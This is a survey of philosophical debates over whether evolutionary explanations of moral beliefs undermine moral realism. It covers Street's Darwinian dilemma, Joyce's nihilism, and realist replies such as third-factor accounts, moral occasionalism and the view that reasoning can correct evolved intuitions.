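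To show that we make moral judgements regardless of their truth, Joyce needs the premise that these judgements would have helped our ancestors to reproduce even if they were not true. It is not enough that they helped, because, as *The Evolutionary Argument for Nihilism* (2022) points out in setting out an earlier version of his argument, mathematical judgements presumably helped too. The contrast with arithmetic is plausible. Someone who has seen three lions enter a thicket and two come out needs to judge correctly that one is still inside, whereas someone who shares food because she thinks she must will gain her partner's trust whether or not there is any such obligation.

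Two parts of Joyce's argument are open to doubt. The first is his claim that a non-moral history completely explains our moral beliefs. A realist may reply that many people oppose race-based voting laws because they have recognised that the laws are unfair. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore questions why anyone should accept Joyce's history as complete before ruling out moral knowledge on other grounds. The second is his inference that a belief is unjustified if we can explain it without appealing to its truth. Sinclair objects that he is justified in believing that the sun will rise tomorrow, although tomorrow's sunrise does not explain his belief. This example refutes the inference as it stands. But the earth's regular motion explains both tomorrow's sunrise and the past sunrises that are his evidence for it. Joyce could require some such connection between moral beliefs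 and moral facts, and a realist would then have to supply one.

### The same premise, opposite conclusions

Street and Joyce can agree that if moral truths are independent of our attitudes, then evolution leaves us unentitled to believe that parents should care for their children. Street adds that we obviously do know such things, so moral truths cannot be independent of our attitudes. She rejects realism to save moral knowledge. Joyce, who is willing to give up that knowledge, concludes that we have no grounds to accept or reject our moral beliefs and should be agnostic about them.

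A mother who accepted Street's argument could still believe that she should care for her child, and would change her mind only about what makes this true. If she accepted Joyce's argument, she would have to stop claiming to know that she should care for her child, though she could love the child just as much.

Neither argument shows that moral beliefs are false. In the earlier version of his argument, Joyce tries to show that they probably are. A paranoid man, John, believes that Sally is out to get him and would believe it whatever she did. His belief is therefore unjustified, but to conclude that it is probably false, we also need independent grounds for thinking it unlikely. *The Evolutionary Argument for Nihilism* finds that Joyce's grounds for thinking moral demands unlikely amount to Harman's argument. If Harman's argument can show that moral demands are unlikely, it leads to nihilism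 without any help from evolution. Joyce has since returned to the stronger conclusion in *Morality: From Error to Fiction*, which offers three arguments against moral facts, including one from the untrustworthiness of moral intuitions. Jaquet (2025), in *Some Concerns about Richard Joyce's Morality*, finds all three unpersuasive.

### The optometrist and the sceptic

Vavova tries to isolate what evolution contributes to arguments like Street's. Suppose you believe that the wall in front of you is green. A sceptic says that all your senses might be deceiving you, and an optometrist says that your test results suggest you are colour-blind. You may be entitled to dismiss the sceptic, who has mentioned only a possibility of error. But you cannot dismiss the optometrist by replying that the wall looks green, because the tests are evidence that your colour vision is unreliable.

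Vavova argues that evolutionary debunkers should model themselves on the optometrist. If they merely demand proof that our moral beliefs are not mistaken, they repeat an old sceptical challenge that applies to every other belief as well. She reconstructs the argument they need as follows:

1. *Realism.* Moral truths are independent of our attitudes.
2. *Influence.* Evolutionary forces have influenced our moral beliefs.
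3. *Off-track.* Those forces favour fitness, meaning success in survival and reproduction, and not independent moral truth.
4. *Gap.* The beliefs that increase fitness and the moral truths come apart.
5. *Mistaken.* So we have good reason to think that our moral beliefs are probably mistaken.

Selection could have favoured moral beliefs only for their effect on fitness and still given us mostly true ones, because beliefs can correlate with truths without tracking them. So *Off-track*, the claim that selection did not track moral truth, does not imply *Gap*, the claim that our moral beliefs do not correlate with it. Some realists offer third-factor accounts, which accept *Off-track* and deny *Gap*.

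Street also sometimes supports the claim that a match would be an amazing coincidence by pointing to the huge number of logically possible evaluative judgements. As Vavova spells out the reasoning, many systems of moral belief are coherent, but only one is right. The odds that ours is right are therefore tiny, and we cannot conclude that it is, because any evidence we have for it already assumes it.

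This argument does not mention evolution and would apply to beings who had never evolved. It is also not specific to morality. There are many coherent systems of belief about the world as a whole, and only one of those is right too, so the same reasoning would undermine all our beliefs, including our belief in evolution. Vavova concludes that debunkers should avoid the argument.

### Can debunkers do without moral assumptions?

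Without the argument from many moralities, the debunking argument depends on *Gap*, the claim that fitness and moral truth diverge. Vavova's main objection is that debunkers cannot establish this claim from a neutral position. It seems plausible because we think morality is about more than having descendants, which is itself a moral view. If debunkers ask us to set aside all our moral views, then for all we know morality might be about survival and reproduction, or about throwing ourselves off cliffs. We then cannot tell whether selection pushed us towards the moral truth or away from it, so we have no evidence of error.

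A debunker might argue from the realist's own moral beliefs. This seems fair, since, as Schechter notes, Street's argument is meant to expose a tension within the realist's own views. Many realists believe that a stranger's suffering matters as much as a neighbour's, and selection probably favoured thinking that it matters less. By these realists' standards, then, selection probably led people away from the truth about strangers. But the same realists also believe that parents should care for their children and that we should return favours, and on these matters selection led people towards what realists consider the truth. This mixed record gives realists reason to distrust some of their moral beliefs, but not most of them. To reach *Mistaken*, debunkers would have to rely on the belief about strangers while refusing to rely on the beliefs about children and favours.

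Debunkers might answer that they do not need to know what the moral truth is, just as a drifting sailor can be confident that she has not reached Bermuda without knowing where the wind has taken her. But the sailor can be confident only because she knows that Bermuda is a small island in a large ocean. A debunker who makes no moral assumptions has no comparable knowledge about the moral truth. If she argues that we are unlikely to have reached it because there are so many possible moralities, she has returned to an argument in which evolution plays no part.

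Schechter's discussion of perception supports Vavova here. If we set aside everything we have learned through our senses, we should expect them to be unreliable, since only a few of the many ways they could have worked would have been accurate. Biology and optics explain why our eyes are reliable, but we learned biology and optics by using our eyes. It would be absurd to stop trusting our eyes for that reason. Perception would fail any test that barred us from relying on the beliefs being tested, so such a test is too strict to show that anything is wrong with moral belief in particular.

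Vavova's objection works less well against Joyce. The Napoleon pill gives you no evidence that Napoleon won, and you can see that it undermines your belief without assuming anything about who won. Vavova would say that lacking reason to think we are right is only the sceptic's complaint. But discovering the pill differs from hearing a sceptic because you learn something specific about the source of one belief. So Joyce may not need *Gap*. He does need the history of our moral beliefs to resemble the pill, with no reasoning or evidence connecting them to the truth, so his argument still depends on the disputed claim that his non-moral history is complete. It also depends on whether such a discovery removes a belief's justification, which is a question about defeat in general and not about evolution.

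The comparison with perception also reveals a remaining problem for realists. When we use our senses to study our senses, we learn how objects cause us to see them. Non-naturalists cannot learn anything similar by using their moral beliefs to study their moral beliefs, because they hold that moral facts cause nothing. Schechter thinks this missing explanation is the real source of Street's argument, and that evolution only draws attention to it. Street herself says her dilemma is not distinctly Darwinian, because any causal explanation of our values would serve if the causes had enough influence and the best account of them left out independent moral truths. The details of evolution matter more for naturalists, since those details could rule out a proposed causal route from moral facts to moral beliefs. Schechter thinks realists of either kind may use moral claims in their answer, because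 they owe an explanation of why their moral beliefs are reliable, not independent proof that the beliefs are true.

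## Replies that evolution pushed us towards moral truth

Some realists explain why moral beliefs are reliable by saying that moral facts helped to produce them. Naturalists can say this most easily, because they think moral facts have effects. Realists who think moral facts cause nothing usually connect the beliefs to the facts through a third factor, such as survival or pleasure. Nearly all these explanations rely on a claim about what is good or what morality is, so much of the dispute is about whether realists are entitled to that claim.

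### Selection for responding to reasons

Parfit's comparison between human reason and a cheetah's speed works best for reasons to believe things. Fresh tracks give a hunter reason to believe that an animal is close, and hunters who responded to such reasons ate better. Parfit thought that people could later use the same ability to recognise other truths, including truths about what they have reason to do, so he did not need to claim that grasping moral truths helped anyone to survive. But hunters who misread tracks went hungry, while nothing similar happened to ancestors who were mistaken about what they owed to strangers, so success at finding animals is weak evidence that the same ability works for morality.

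Artiga, in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, makes a more direct case that moral beliefs could track moral facts. Street treats the tracking account as a rival to her adaptive link account, on which moral beliefs spread because they got people to act in useful ways. Artiga argues that both can be true. Crickets have fine hairs at the rear of the abdomen that sense moving air. When an approaching predator disturbs the air, the hairs set off nerve cells that make the cricket flee away from it. This system could evolve only because the nerve cells fired often enough when a predator was near *and* the cricket then fled, since an accurate signal would not have helped a cricket that stayed put.

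On this view, Street is right that moral beliefs helped our ancestors by changing what they did, but perception helped them in the same way. Noticing a predator brings no benefit unless it leads to action. So the way moral beliefs helped our ancestors doesn't show that the accuracy of those beliefs was irrelevant.

This is a good answer to the complaint that grasping a moral truth would not by itself have helped anyone. But the comparison works only if moral facts play the same explanatory role as the predator. To explain why fleeing helped crickets, we have to mention predators, since fleeing from nothing would have wasted energy. To explain why feeding children helped parents leave descendants, we have to mention that children need food, but we do not seem to have to add that parents *should* feed them. Moral facts could play this role only if they were natural facts, such as facts about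 what children need, or took their causal powers from such facts. Artiga points out that some realists hold views of this kind, including Shafer-Landau, who, unlike most other non-naturalists, thinks moral facts have causal powers.

Artiga does not defend any of these views. He thinks that realists already had to explain how moral facts could cause anything, and that Street's dilemma adds nothing to that problem. He imagines someone who argues against the existence of angels, first because it is unclear how angels could have effects, and then because our beliefs about angels probably do not track them. The second argument depends entirely on the first.

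Artiga also says that defenders of tracking can borrow Street's explanation of the bias against outsiders, since they accept the adaptive link account too. They can, but then accuracy plays no part in explaining this deep moral tendency, and they need a way to tell which tendencies accuracy does help explain. He says he has not shown that moral beliefs track moral facts, only that the usual objections do not rule this out.

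### Moral facts as facts about living together

In *Morality in a Natural World*, Copp defends a naturalist theory, which he calls society-centred, that could fill this gap. Roughly, a moral claim is true if the code that would best enable a society to meet its basic needs contains a corresponding rule. Societies need to maintain their population, get their members to cooperate and live peacefully with their neighbours. On this theory, parents should care for their children because a society whose code did not require it would struggle to survive. The theory is realist because whether a code would meet a society's needs does not depend on whether anyone approves of it.

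Copp uses the theory to explain why evolved beliefs would be roughly right. Selection favoured tendencies that helped our ancestors to live in groups, and a code that meets a society's needs has to encourage many of the same tendencies. He calls the result "quasi-tracking". It requires evolved beliefs to be close enough to the truth for reflection to improve them, but selection need not have favoured them because they were true. The theory also allows for evolved mistakes. Hostility to outsiders may have helped our ancestors to reproduce, but a code that encourages it makes it harder for a society to live at peace with its neighbours.

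Street replies to Copp, as she does to other naturalists, that selection has influenced the judgements he used to choose his theory. If people had evolved with the inclinations of lions, they might have found a theory based on dominance just as plausible. She agrees that our moral beliefs largely coincide with what was useful, but she wants an explanation of why the useful beliefs should also be true. She thinks Copp's theory of what moral truth is assumes the answer.

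Copp answers that he does not have to prove the theory. Street claimed that realists have no acceptable account of how evolution and moral truth are related, and a coherent theory that fits the biology is a counterexample to that claim even if nobody has established it. Copp also supports the theory by considering the purpose of moral codes, which is to enable people to live together, and not just by checking its verdicts on particular cases.

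His first point seems right. The second is less effective, because someone could agree about the purpose of moral codes and still ask whether she ought to follow the code that serves that purpose best. Suppose a society under siege would best meet its needs by abandoning its disabled members. If the theory implies that abandoning them would be right, many people will reject the theory. If Copp adjusts it to avoid that implication, he is relying on the intuitions that Street distrusts. Korman and Locke, in *Evolutionary Debunking and Moral Relativism*, consider this a general weakness of naturalist theories, which tend to have very counterintuitive implications about right and wrong.

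The philosophers Kim Sterelny and Ben Fraser propose that moral facts are facts about cooperation and about the practices that support or undermine it. Unlike Copp, they think that selection favoured moral beliefs partly because they were true. People who understand what keeps cooperation going can use that knowledge in situations that no fixed instinct could have prepared them for. A forager who can see that an unfair division of today's meat will break up next week's hunting party is better off than one who can't. The fact that makes the division unfair also explains why noticing it helps the forager, so moral facts do fill the predator's role.

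The proposal fits the evidence that societies all over the world praise cooperative behaviour. But Sterelny and Fraser think that it vindicates morality only in part, because selection for true beliefs was only one of several evolutionary sources of moral thinking. The proposal also leaves out something that many people consider central to morality. Slaveholders can cooperate very successfully with one another, and the facts about what sustains their cooperation do not obviously include that they should free their slaves. Sterelny and Fraser could say that wider cooperation would be better, but they would then have to explain "better" in terms of cooperation too, and a community that used "good" for something else might not accept that explanation.

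### Survival as the third factor

Non-naturalists cannot use any of these theories. Enoch (2010), in *The epistemological challenge to metanormative realism*, proposes an explanation for them. He argues that the hardest thing for realists to explain is the correlation between our normative beliefs and independent normative truths. He explains it by what he calls a pre-established harmony, a phrase that comes from the philosopher Gottfried Leibniz. Leibniz thought that mind and body never affect each other but stay in step, like two well-made clocks, because God set them up that way. In Enoch's version, evolution does God's work. The explanation runs roughly as follows:

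1. Survival is at least somewhat good.
2. Whatever promotes survival is, to that extent, good as well.
3. Selection pushed our ancestors towards valuing what promoted survival.
4. So selection pushed them towards valuing things that are in fact good.

The first two steps are moral premises and the third is a causal one. Korman and Locke (2020), in *Against Minimalist Responses to Moral Debunking Arguments*, show how this kind of explanation applies to the belief that feeding one's children is good. Feeding children keeps them alive, and would have done so in any circumstances that could easily have arisen, so it would have been good in all those circumstances. Parents would also have believed it was good in those circumstances, because the belief leads them to feed their children, and selection favours parents who do. The belief is therefore true and could not easily have been false, even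 though its truth did nothing to cause it.

Lenman (2014), in *Deliberation, Schmeliberation*, points out that the explanation still includes a piece of luck, as Enoch concedes. Survival happens to be good, but that is not why evolution promotes it. Still, one lucky match is easier to accept than a separate one for each of thousands of moral beliefs.

Killoren and Sparks (2024), in *Moral Occasionalism*, raise the different problem that false beliefs can serve good ends. Suppose that everyone ought to promote the general happiness, but that people are good at looking after themselves and hopeless at helping others. People would then be happier overall if everyone falsely believed that they should care only about themselves. So evolution could promote something good without giving people true moral beliefs.

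This objection is weak against the belief that feeding children is good, because feeding them is good if it promotes survival. It is stronger against beliefs about fairness, rights and duty. For example, the belief that one must obey the chief might help a group survive even if no one has a duty to obey him.

Killoren and Sparks also doubt that evolution promotes good things. In nature, the sick and weak often die without help, and many animals can feed themselves only by making others suffer. Enoch can reply that survival is only somewhat good, so it can come with much that is worse. But selection favours leaving more descendants than others do, not survival in general. Organisms often do this at others' expense, and it is not obviously even somewhat good.

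### Minds that can think of rights

The philosopher Erik Wielenberg proposes a third factor that leaves less to luck. According to Moral Apologetics' *Wielenberg on Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, this factor is a set of evolved mental capacities such as reason. His moral premise, which he says is widely accepted, is that if rights exist at all, any creature with certain mental capacities is guaranteed to have them. His causal premise is that these capacities evolved because they helped creatures survive and reproduce.

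Suppose a woman believes that she has a right not to be killed for sport. She could not believe this without a mind capable of thinking about rights. If having such a mind is enough to give her rights, then the mind that allows her to form the belief also makes it true. A creature without such a mind could not mistakenly believe that it had rights, because it could not think about rights at all.

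The explanation is neat but covers few beliefs. A slaveholder can think about rights, so he is correct that he has some, but the explanation is compatible with his believing that his slaves have none. It does not show which rights anyone has. If babies have rights, it does not explain why people are right about that, since babies cannot yet think about rights. The moral premise begins "if rights exist at all", so it gives no reason to believe that they do.

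### Pleasure and pain

In *Darwin and Moral Realism*, Skarsaune starts from the moral premise that pleasure is usually good, and pain usually bad, for the person who feels it. His causal premise is that selection influenced what people value largely by influencing what they enjoy. Our ancestors who enjoyed nutritious food, sex, their children's welfare and high standing in the group pursued these things more vigorously and left more descendants. People also tend to judge that what they enjoy is good, and if pleasure is usually good, these judgements are usually true.

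On this account, selection made the company of children pleasant for parents, which both made it good for them and led them to believe it was good. But Skarsaune treats the goodness of pleasure itself as an independent truth, which selection did not create and which would hold whatever creatures happened to enjoy.

Unlike Enoch, Skarsaune does not need to assert his moral premise, because he also considers what follows if it is false. We would then be wrong to think that a headache is a reason to take an aspirin, that root-canal surgery is better with an anaesthetic, or that army cooks have reason to make the food tasty. Many of our beliefs about value would therefore be false whatever we said about evolution or realism. Realists must admit that if pain is not usually bad, evolution has led people badly astray, but this is no special objection to realism, because everyone else should admit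 it too.

The argument shows that realists can accept evolution's influence on our moral beliefs without being committed to scepticism. It does not show that pleasure is good or that we know it is. Skarsaune says he is defending conditional claims, not claims about how much moral knowledge we have.

His account also covers only part of morality. The tendencies to repay people in kind, to admire altruists and to favour one's own group do not seem to work through pleasure. Skarsaune replies that these tendencies influence us less strongly. Christian ethics rejects returning ill for ill, Nietzsche rejected the admiration of altruism, and most people Skarsaune knows reject the bias against outsiders. He does not expect these brief remarks to settle the matter. Parental duty is a harder case for him. Someone who gets up for the fourth time in a night to feed a baby may take no pleasure in it but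 still believe that she should. His premise concerns only what is good or bad for the person who feels the pleasure or pain.

### Whether the badness of pain depends on attitudes

Street anticipates a reply based on pain and argues that realists cannot use it. She asks whether a sensation can be a pain if the creature feeling it doesn't see it as a reason to do something to stop it. If it can, there could be creatures that naturally enjoy pain and seek it out, which she finds highly implausible. If it can't, the badness of pain depends on how the sufferer evaluates the sensation, so pain would not be an example of something bad independently of everyone's evaluative attitudes.

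Skarsaune answers that Street runs together four states of mind:

- disliking a sensation
- being motivated to stop it
- believing that one has a reason to stop it
- believing that it is bad

A mouse with a broken leg can be in pain even though it has no beliefs about reasons or value. So pain may require dislike, and perhaps motivation, but it does not require evaluative beliefs. Skarsaune adds that leading realists never claimed the badness of pain is independent of dislike. Parfit thought disliking a sensation is part of what makes it painful. Thomas Nagel thought people in pain feel an involuntary aversion to it, but still used pain as a central example of objective badness.

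Skarsaune concludes that we should define realism as independence from beliefs and judgements, not from every evaluative attitude. This change is unnecessary because realism rules out dependence only on the attitudes of whoever is doing the judging. Realists can hold that a sensation is bad partly because the sufferer dislikes it, and that this is true whatever anyone thinks about whether disliked sensations are bad. Street's argument does not count against this position, but she can still ask how realists know that disliked sensations are bad, since selection would have encouraged people to think so whether or not it was true.

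### Do these explanations assume what is in doubt?

Enoch says it is hard to deny that survival is good. Lenman similarly replies that of course creatures who evolved as we did find it hard to deny. If evolution has put our moral intuitions in doubt, it seems illegitimate to use one of them to restore our confidence in the rest. Realists have taken this worry seriously too, and Korman and Locke list Shafer-Landau's *Evolutionary Debunking, Moral Realism and Moral Knowledge* (2012) among the works that raise it.

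Korman and Locke think that third-factor accounts fail, but not because they beg the question. They consider three things the charge might mean.

- The realist uses a premise that her opponent disputes. If that were always forbidden, a single meeting with someone who doubts everything would leave us with no justified beliefs.
- She trusts her moral thinking without independent evidence that it is reliable. But people also trust perception and memory without such evidence, and a demand for it could never end, since the evidence would have to come from some further source.
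- She uses moral beliefs to argue that her moral beliefs are reliable. People do the same with other subjects.

Klenk, in *Can Moral Realists Deflect Defeat due to Evolutionary Explanations of Morality?*, illustrates the last point with an example from arithmetic. Someone who wonders whether her mathematical beliefs are reliable might calculate the 42nd decimal place of pi and compare the result with the answer she believes is right, 9. She has to rely on some mathematical beliefs to do this check.

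Using a third-factor account to defend our moral beliefs is usually compared to using our eyes to study eyesight. But people who studied eyesight this way found faults in it, such as the blind spot and the way a straight stick looks bent in water. It is harder to see how a third-factor account could reveal faults in its user's moral beliefs. Intelligent lions might believe that a male should kill cubs that are not his own. One of them could argue that it is good for a male to leave more descendants than his rivals, that selection favoured beliefs that help him to do so, and that the lions' belief about cubs is therefore probably true. This argument has the same form as Enoch's and would reassure the lions just as well.

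The lions example shows that a third-factor account gives us no new reason to think that our moral beliefs are true. It explains how they could be reliable if some of them are already true. This applies to the accounts of Enoch, Wielenberg and Skarsaune, and also to Copp's claim that his theory is at least a counterexample to Street. The example does not show that we should give up our own moral premise, and we may be entitled to think, as most of us do, that the lions' premise is false.

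These replies are all meant to show that moral knowledge is possible if realism is true, not that we have it. Showing that it is possible may be enough against Street, who assumes that we have moral knowledge, but it would not satisfy Joyce, who doesn't make that assumption.

### Korman and Locke's explanatory constraint

Korman and Locke allow the realist to start out trusting her moral beliefs, but think she loses that right once she admits that moral facts did not help to produce them. They support this with imaginary cases. In one, Jack sees a streak in a cloud chamber and believes that a proton caused it. He believes this only because some Martians, who had convinced him of their superior intellect, told him that protons cause such streaks. He then learns that the Martians knew no physics and said it because they like the sound of the word "proton".

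Clearly Jack should give up his belief, but he could defend it much as Enoch defends our moral beliefs. Suppose Martian psychology guarantees that Martians like the word "proton", so they could not easily have told him anything else. The laws of physics guarantee that protons cause the streaks. Jack could then reason that his belief is true and could not easily have been false. This reasoning doesn't help him, because it relies on the belief about protons that he no longer has any right to hold.

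Another case is closer to evolution. Neora has a strong intuition that there is an all-powerful deity. She learns that she lives in a computer simulation, whose designers found that they could produce conscious beings only by disposing them to believe in such a deity. If the deity exists, it had nothing to do with her belief. She would not have existed without the belief, so she could not easily have lacked it, but she should still give it up.

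Korman and Locke conclude from such cases that you should withhold a belief about some subject if you think the belief neither explains nor is explained by any facts about that subject. The explanation need not involve the very fact believed. Someone who sees a fire in a fireplace can justifiably believe that smoke is coming out of the chimney, although that smoke did not cause her belief. Other facts about smoke and chimneys, which she observed in the past, help to explain it. Non-naturalists cannot defend their moral beliefs this way, since they think that no moral facts help to explain them.

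A natural response is to relax the rule, so that a belief is acceptable if a single fact, or "third factor", explains both the belief and its truth. The belief about smoke would then be justified because the fire explains both the belief and the smoke, and survival could justify the belief about feeding children in the same way. Korman and Locke reply with a variation on Jack's case, in which Jack learns in an ordinary way that a proton has just passed through a cloud chamber and infers, without looking, that there is a streak in it. The proton explains both the streak and his belief in it. But he connects protons with streaks only because he trusts the Martians, so he should still suspend judgement. They conclude that a third factor does not help a realist who relies on a moral belief of the same doubtful kind to connect survival with goodness.

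If Korman and Locke are right, realists have to say that moral facts help explain moral beliefs. The two philosophers mention several ways to do so, including naturalism, a God who knows the moral facts and guides evolution accordingly, and some form of rational insight into moral truth. All of these have problems, but the argument doesn't rule them out.

They acknowledge a problem with the rule. Past sunsets help to explain our belief that the sun will set in the west tomorrow, which is a belief about sunsets. But it is also a belief about the future, and no facts about the future explain it. Without some way of deciding which subjects count, the rule might require us to give up good beliefs about tomorrow.

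### Moral occasionalism

Killoren (2021) uses this problem in *An Occasionalist Response to Korman and Locke*. If the rule requires a belief to have an explanatory connection with *all* of its subjects, it forbids us to believe that the sun will burn out in five billion years, which is absurd. If the rule requires a connection with *at least one* of them, non-naturalists can satisfy it. They can say that ethics studies both moral facts and the natural facts that make acts right or wrong, so that both belong to a single subject. These natural facts certainly help to explain moral beliefs.

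Killoren calls the resulting view moral occasionalism. The name comes from seventeenth-century occasionalists such as Nicolas Malebranche, who thought that God causes both events in the world and our experiences of them, so that the two match without affecting each other. In Killoren's view, ordinary natural facts take God's place. When an observer sees children burning a cat, the cat's pain both makes the act wrong and leads her to believe that it is wrong. Her belief is therefore true, although the wrongness had no effect on her.

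Like Enoch, occasionalists give a third-factor account, but they look for the third factor in what people notice when they make a judgement, while he looks for it in the distant evolutionary past. Killoren and Sparks compare the two accounts to two explanations of good eyesight, one based on its usefulness to our ancestors and the other on the structure of the eye. Occasionalists do not have to say that evolution promotes anything good. They also have a simple explanation of many moral errors. For example, someone who does not notice that his joke has hurt a friend may wrongly think it harmless.

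But one has to respond correctly to the relevant fact as well as notice it. Killoren and Sparks illustrate this with two people who see a model sheep in a field. The model has attracted a real sheep, which is standing out of sight behind it. Mary takes the model for a real sheep, so her belief that there is a sheep in the field is true by luck. Bo recognises the model, knows that such models attract sheep and infers that a real sheep is nearby. Killoren and Sparks think that we are like Bo, because we take a promise to create an obligation rather than mistaking the promise for the obligation itself.

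Bo's belief is good only if she has a good source for thinking that models attract sheep. If she read it in an unreliable journal, she is no better off than Jack with his Martians. So occasionalists have to explain how people know that pain makes it wrong to burn a cat, or that promises create obligations. Killoren and Sparks suggest that further facts can sometimes explain this. For example, we may recognise that a promise creates an obligation partly because we know that it was not made under duress. But unless such explanations can go on for ever, they eventually reach basic moral principles, and occasionalists need another account of how we know those.

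Killoren and Sparks admit that, on their view, people are fortunate to have evolved to respond to the right facts. They also report that Korman and Locke have since replaced their original rule with one on which a belief is defeated if the person isn't entitled to think her reasons support it. Occasionalists can accept this rule and insist that we *are* entitled to treat an animal's pain as a reason to think an act wrong. They may be right, but the intelligent lions would say the same about their reasons for killing cubs. Killoren says he has given no positive argument for occasionalism and has shown only that, if true, it would protect non-naturalists from the original rule. So occasionalism, too, is an account of how moral knowledge is possible.

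### Moral truths that follow from moral concepts

The philosophers Terence Cuneo and Russ Shafer-Landau may have a stronger account of basic moral principles. They argue that some moral claims are conceptual truths, such as that there is always something wrong with killing people purely for fun. Someone who denied this would not fully understand what "wrong" means, much as someone who thinks a bachelor can have a wife does not understand "bachelor". Evolution might have left us with no moral concepts, but it could not have given us a moral code that contradicted these claims, since a code that approved of killing people purely for fun would not be a moral one.

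If this is correct, there are fewer conceivable moralities, and less of a match between moral beliefs and moral truth to explain. People could also know some moral truths just by understanding their own concepts, so moral knowledge would be more than a mere possibility. The intelligent lions would not be a rival moral community with premises as good as ours, because a code that strayed far enough from these claims would not be a moral code.

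One objection is that people who deny such claims do not always seem confused about words. An egoist who says that nothing is wrong with killing for fun, as long as he gets away with it, appears to disagree with the rest of us about morality, and we seem to understand him. Cuneo and Shafer-Landau can answer that conceptual truths need not be obvious, and that someone can use a word fluently without fully grasping the concept it expresses.

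A second objection is harder to answer. It may be a conceptual truth that witches have magical powers, but nobody can find out whether witches exist by thinking about the concept. Likewise, someone might agree that killing for fun is wrong if anything is, and still doubt whether anything is. Cuneo and Shafer-Landau mean to exclude this doubt, because on their view the concept guarantees that such killing *is* wrong, not just that it would be if there were moral facts. But then it is unclear how a concept we inherited from evolution and culture could guarantee so much. The lions might have their own concept, "schwrong", that applies by definition to sparing a rival's cubs. They would make no conceptual mistake in using it, and we cannot learn why anyone, lion or human, should be guided by our concept of wrongness instead of theirs just by understanding ours.

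## Whether moral reasoning can correct evolved intuitions

Moral realists do not have to show that evolution pushed people towards moral truth if people can find it for themselves. Understanding quantum theory or topology did not help anyone's ancestors leave more descendants, but people understand both by training abilities that evolved for other purposes. They may have discovered moral truths in the same way.

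### Believing something for a reason

FitzPatrick (2017), in *Human altruism, evolution and moral philosophy*, defends this reply by considering how we explain beliefs. Someone asked why she believes that there are infinitely many primes may give Euclid's proof. If you multiply the primes on any finite list and add one, no prime on the list divides the result, so the list must omit a prime. If she follows the proof, that explains her belief. It would be strange to look instead for a cause in her upbringing, though we would look for an outside cause if a hypnotist had planted the belief.

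FitzPatrick thinks we can explain some moral beliefs in the same way. His example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is someone who believes that human trafficking is wrong. Asked why, she says that it causes terrible suffering and violates its victims' dignity and rights. According to realists like FitzPatrick, these features make trafficking wrong, and she has recognised that they do. She therefore believes that trafficking is wrong *because* it is wrong, so her belief tracks the moral truth.

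The general idea behind this, which he calls the autonomy assumption, is that people can reason by standards that suit the subject and don't merely follow evolved instincts. Someone who denied this about every subject would have no reason to trust biologists about evolution. Instinct also seems a poor explanation of some moral beliefs, such as the belief that people should stop having children.

FitzPatrick argues only that science leaves open the possibility that people have moral knowledge, so realists need not accept that evolution and other "morally blind" causes fully explain what people believe. This fairly answers the claim that biology has refuted realism. But an anti-realist can explain the belief about trafficking just as easily, by saying that the woman cares about suffering and has noticed how much of it trafficking causes.

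The psychologist Jonathan Haidt thinks that most moral judgements are gut reactions, and that people invent reasons for them afterwards. One study he cites asked people about offensive but harmless acts, such as cleaning a toilet with the national flag. Participants' feelings predicted their judgements better than their views about harm did. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that participants may have had a reason unrelated to harm, namely that the act is disrespectful. Haidt accepts that reasoning sometimes produces moral judgements and mentions philosophers as likely examples. If he is right that it rarely does, FitzPatrick's account might be true but apply to few people's beliefs.

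### Contaminated tools

Street compares evolution's influence on people's values to wind and tides pushing a boat bound for Bermuda. She anticipates that a realist might reply that reasoning can correct for this influence, as a compass and a little steering can correct the boat's course. Street agrees that reflection has greatly changed what people value. But she argues that people can test their values only against other evolved values, so they have nothing like a compass that works independently of the wind. If evolution led people astray in most of their values, she says, testing them this way is like sorting contaminated materials with contaminated tools.

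FitzPatrick answers that Street has not shown that evolution has distorted the judgments we use to assess our moral intuitions. She infers this from her claim that evolution has thoroughly influenced all our values, which he disputes.

McKay (2023), in *Can Rational Reflection Save Moral Knowledge from Debunking?*, tries to support Street's conclusion without assuming that most of our considered moral beliefs are wrong. He accepts that truth-blind causes can be harmless. You believe that a table is red partly because the lights are on, and they would be on whatever colour it was, but the table's colour also affects what you believe. The question is whether moral truth could affect moral beliefs in a similar way, through reflection. McKay argues that it probably could not:

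1. Nobody can begin to reflect on whether an act is wrong without some notion of what makes acts wrong.
2. If that notion came from earlier reflection, the earlier reflection needed a starting point too. So reflection must eventually depend on unreflective moral intuitions.
3. Evolution shaped those intuitions, and did so regardless of whether they were true, so they are probably misleading.
4. Reasoning from misleading intuitions probably leads to misleading conclusions.

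McKay compares the moral reasoner to a scientist whose incompetent assistants have given him inaccurate data. Thinking carefully about the data will not make it accurate. The scientist might correct it using something he has learned elsewhere, but McKay says morality has no "elsewhere". FitzPatrick suggests that people learn about value partly through emotional experience, which they can train. McKay asks how anyone could know which training was right without already relying on moral intuitions.

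McKay seems right that moral reflection needs a starting point. The third step is less secure, because intuitions that evolved regardless of moral truth may still match it, as defenders of third-factor accounts maintain. FitzPatrick quotes Enoch's view that if our first moral beliefs were not too far off, reasoning could bring them closer to the truth by removing inconsistencies and arbitrary distinctions. How well this works depends on the kind of mistakes people began with. A navigator with five compasses can tell if one is faulty because it disagrees with the others, but not if all five point ten degrees too far east. Likewise, people can discover that their bias against outsiders is a mistake if it conflicts with most of what they believe about suffering and fairness, but they could not discover a mistake that all their moral intuitions shared.

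A realist could look for moral beliefs that evolution did not shape. Shafer-Landau proposes starting from beliefs that bring no reproductive advantage, such as the belief that all people have equal moral worth. McKay replies that this would not help, because natural selection is normally what makes unreflective abilities accurate. He argues that selection shaped moral intuitions for usefulness rather than truth, and that nothing weeded out inaccurate versions of the intuitions it did not shape. McKay, who believes in God, makes an exception if God guided the process. His argument shows that a belief is not trustworthy merely because it is useless for reproduction, but not knowing why an intuition would be accurate is different from having evidence that it is inaccurate.

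### What checks mathematics and physics have

If evolved starting points make moral reasoning unreliable, we might expect them to make physics unreliable too. McKay answers that physics had better starting points, because selection favoured roughly accurate beliefs about numbers and causes, which physicists and mathematicians later refined.

Good starting points cannot be the whole explanation, because physicists have also corrected bad ones. Whether two distant events happen at the same time can depend on the observer's motion. Nearly everyone intuitively assumes otherwise, and that assumption served our ancestors well, but physicists gave it up because a theory without it better predicted their measurements. Mathematicians cannot measure whether there are infinitely many primes, but they can check each step of a proof, and physicists and engineers would soon notice if ordinary arithmetic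 gave wrong answers.

Moral philosophers test theories by their implications for particular cases. If a theory implies that a surgeon may kill one patient to save five, most people count this against the theory. But that judgment is itself a moral intuition, so it can show that the theory and the intuition conflict, but not which of them is mistaken.

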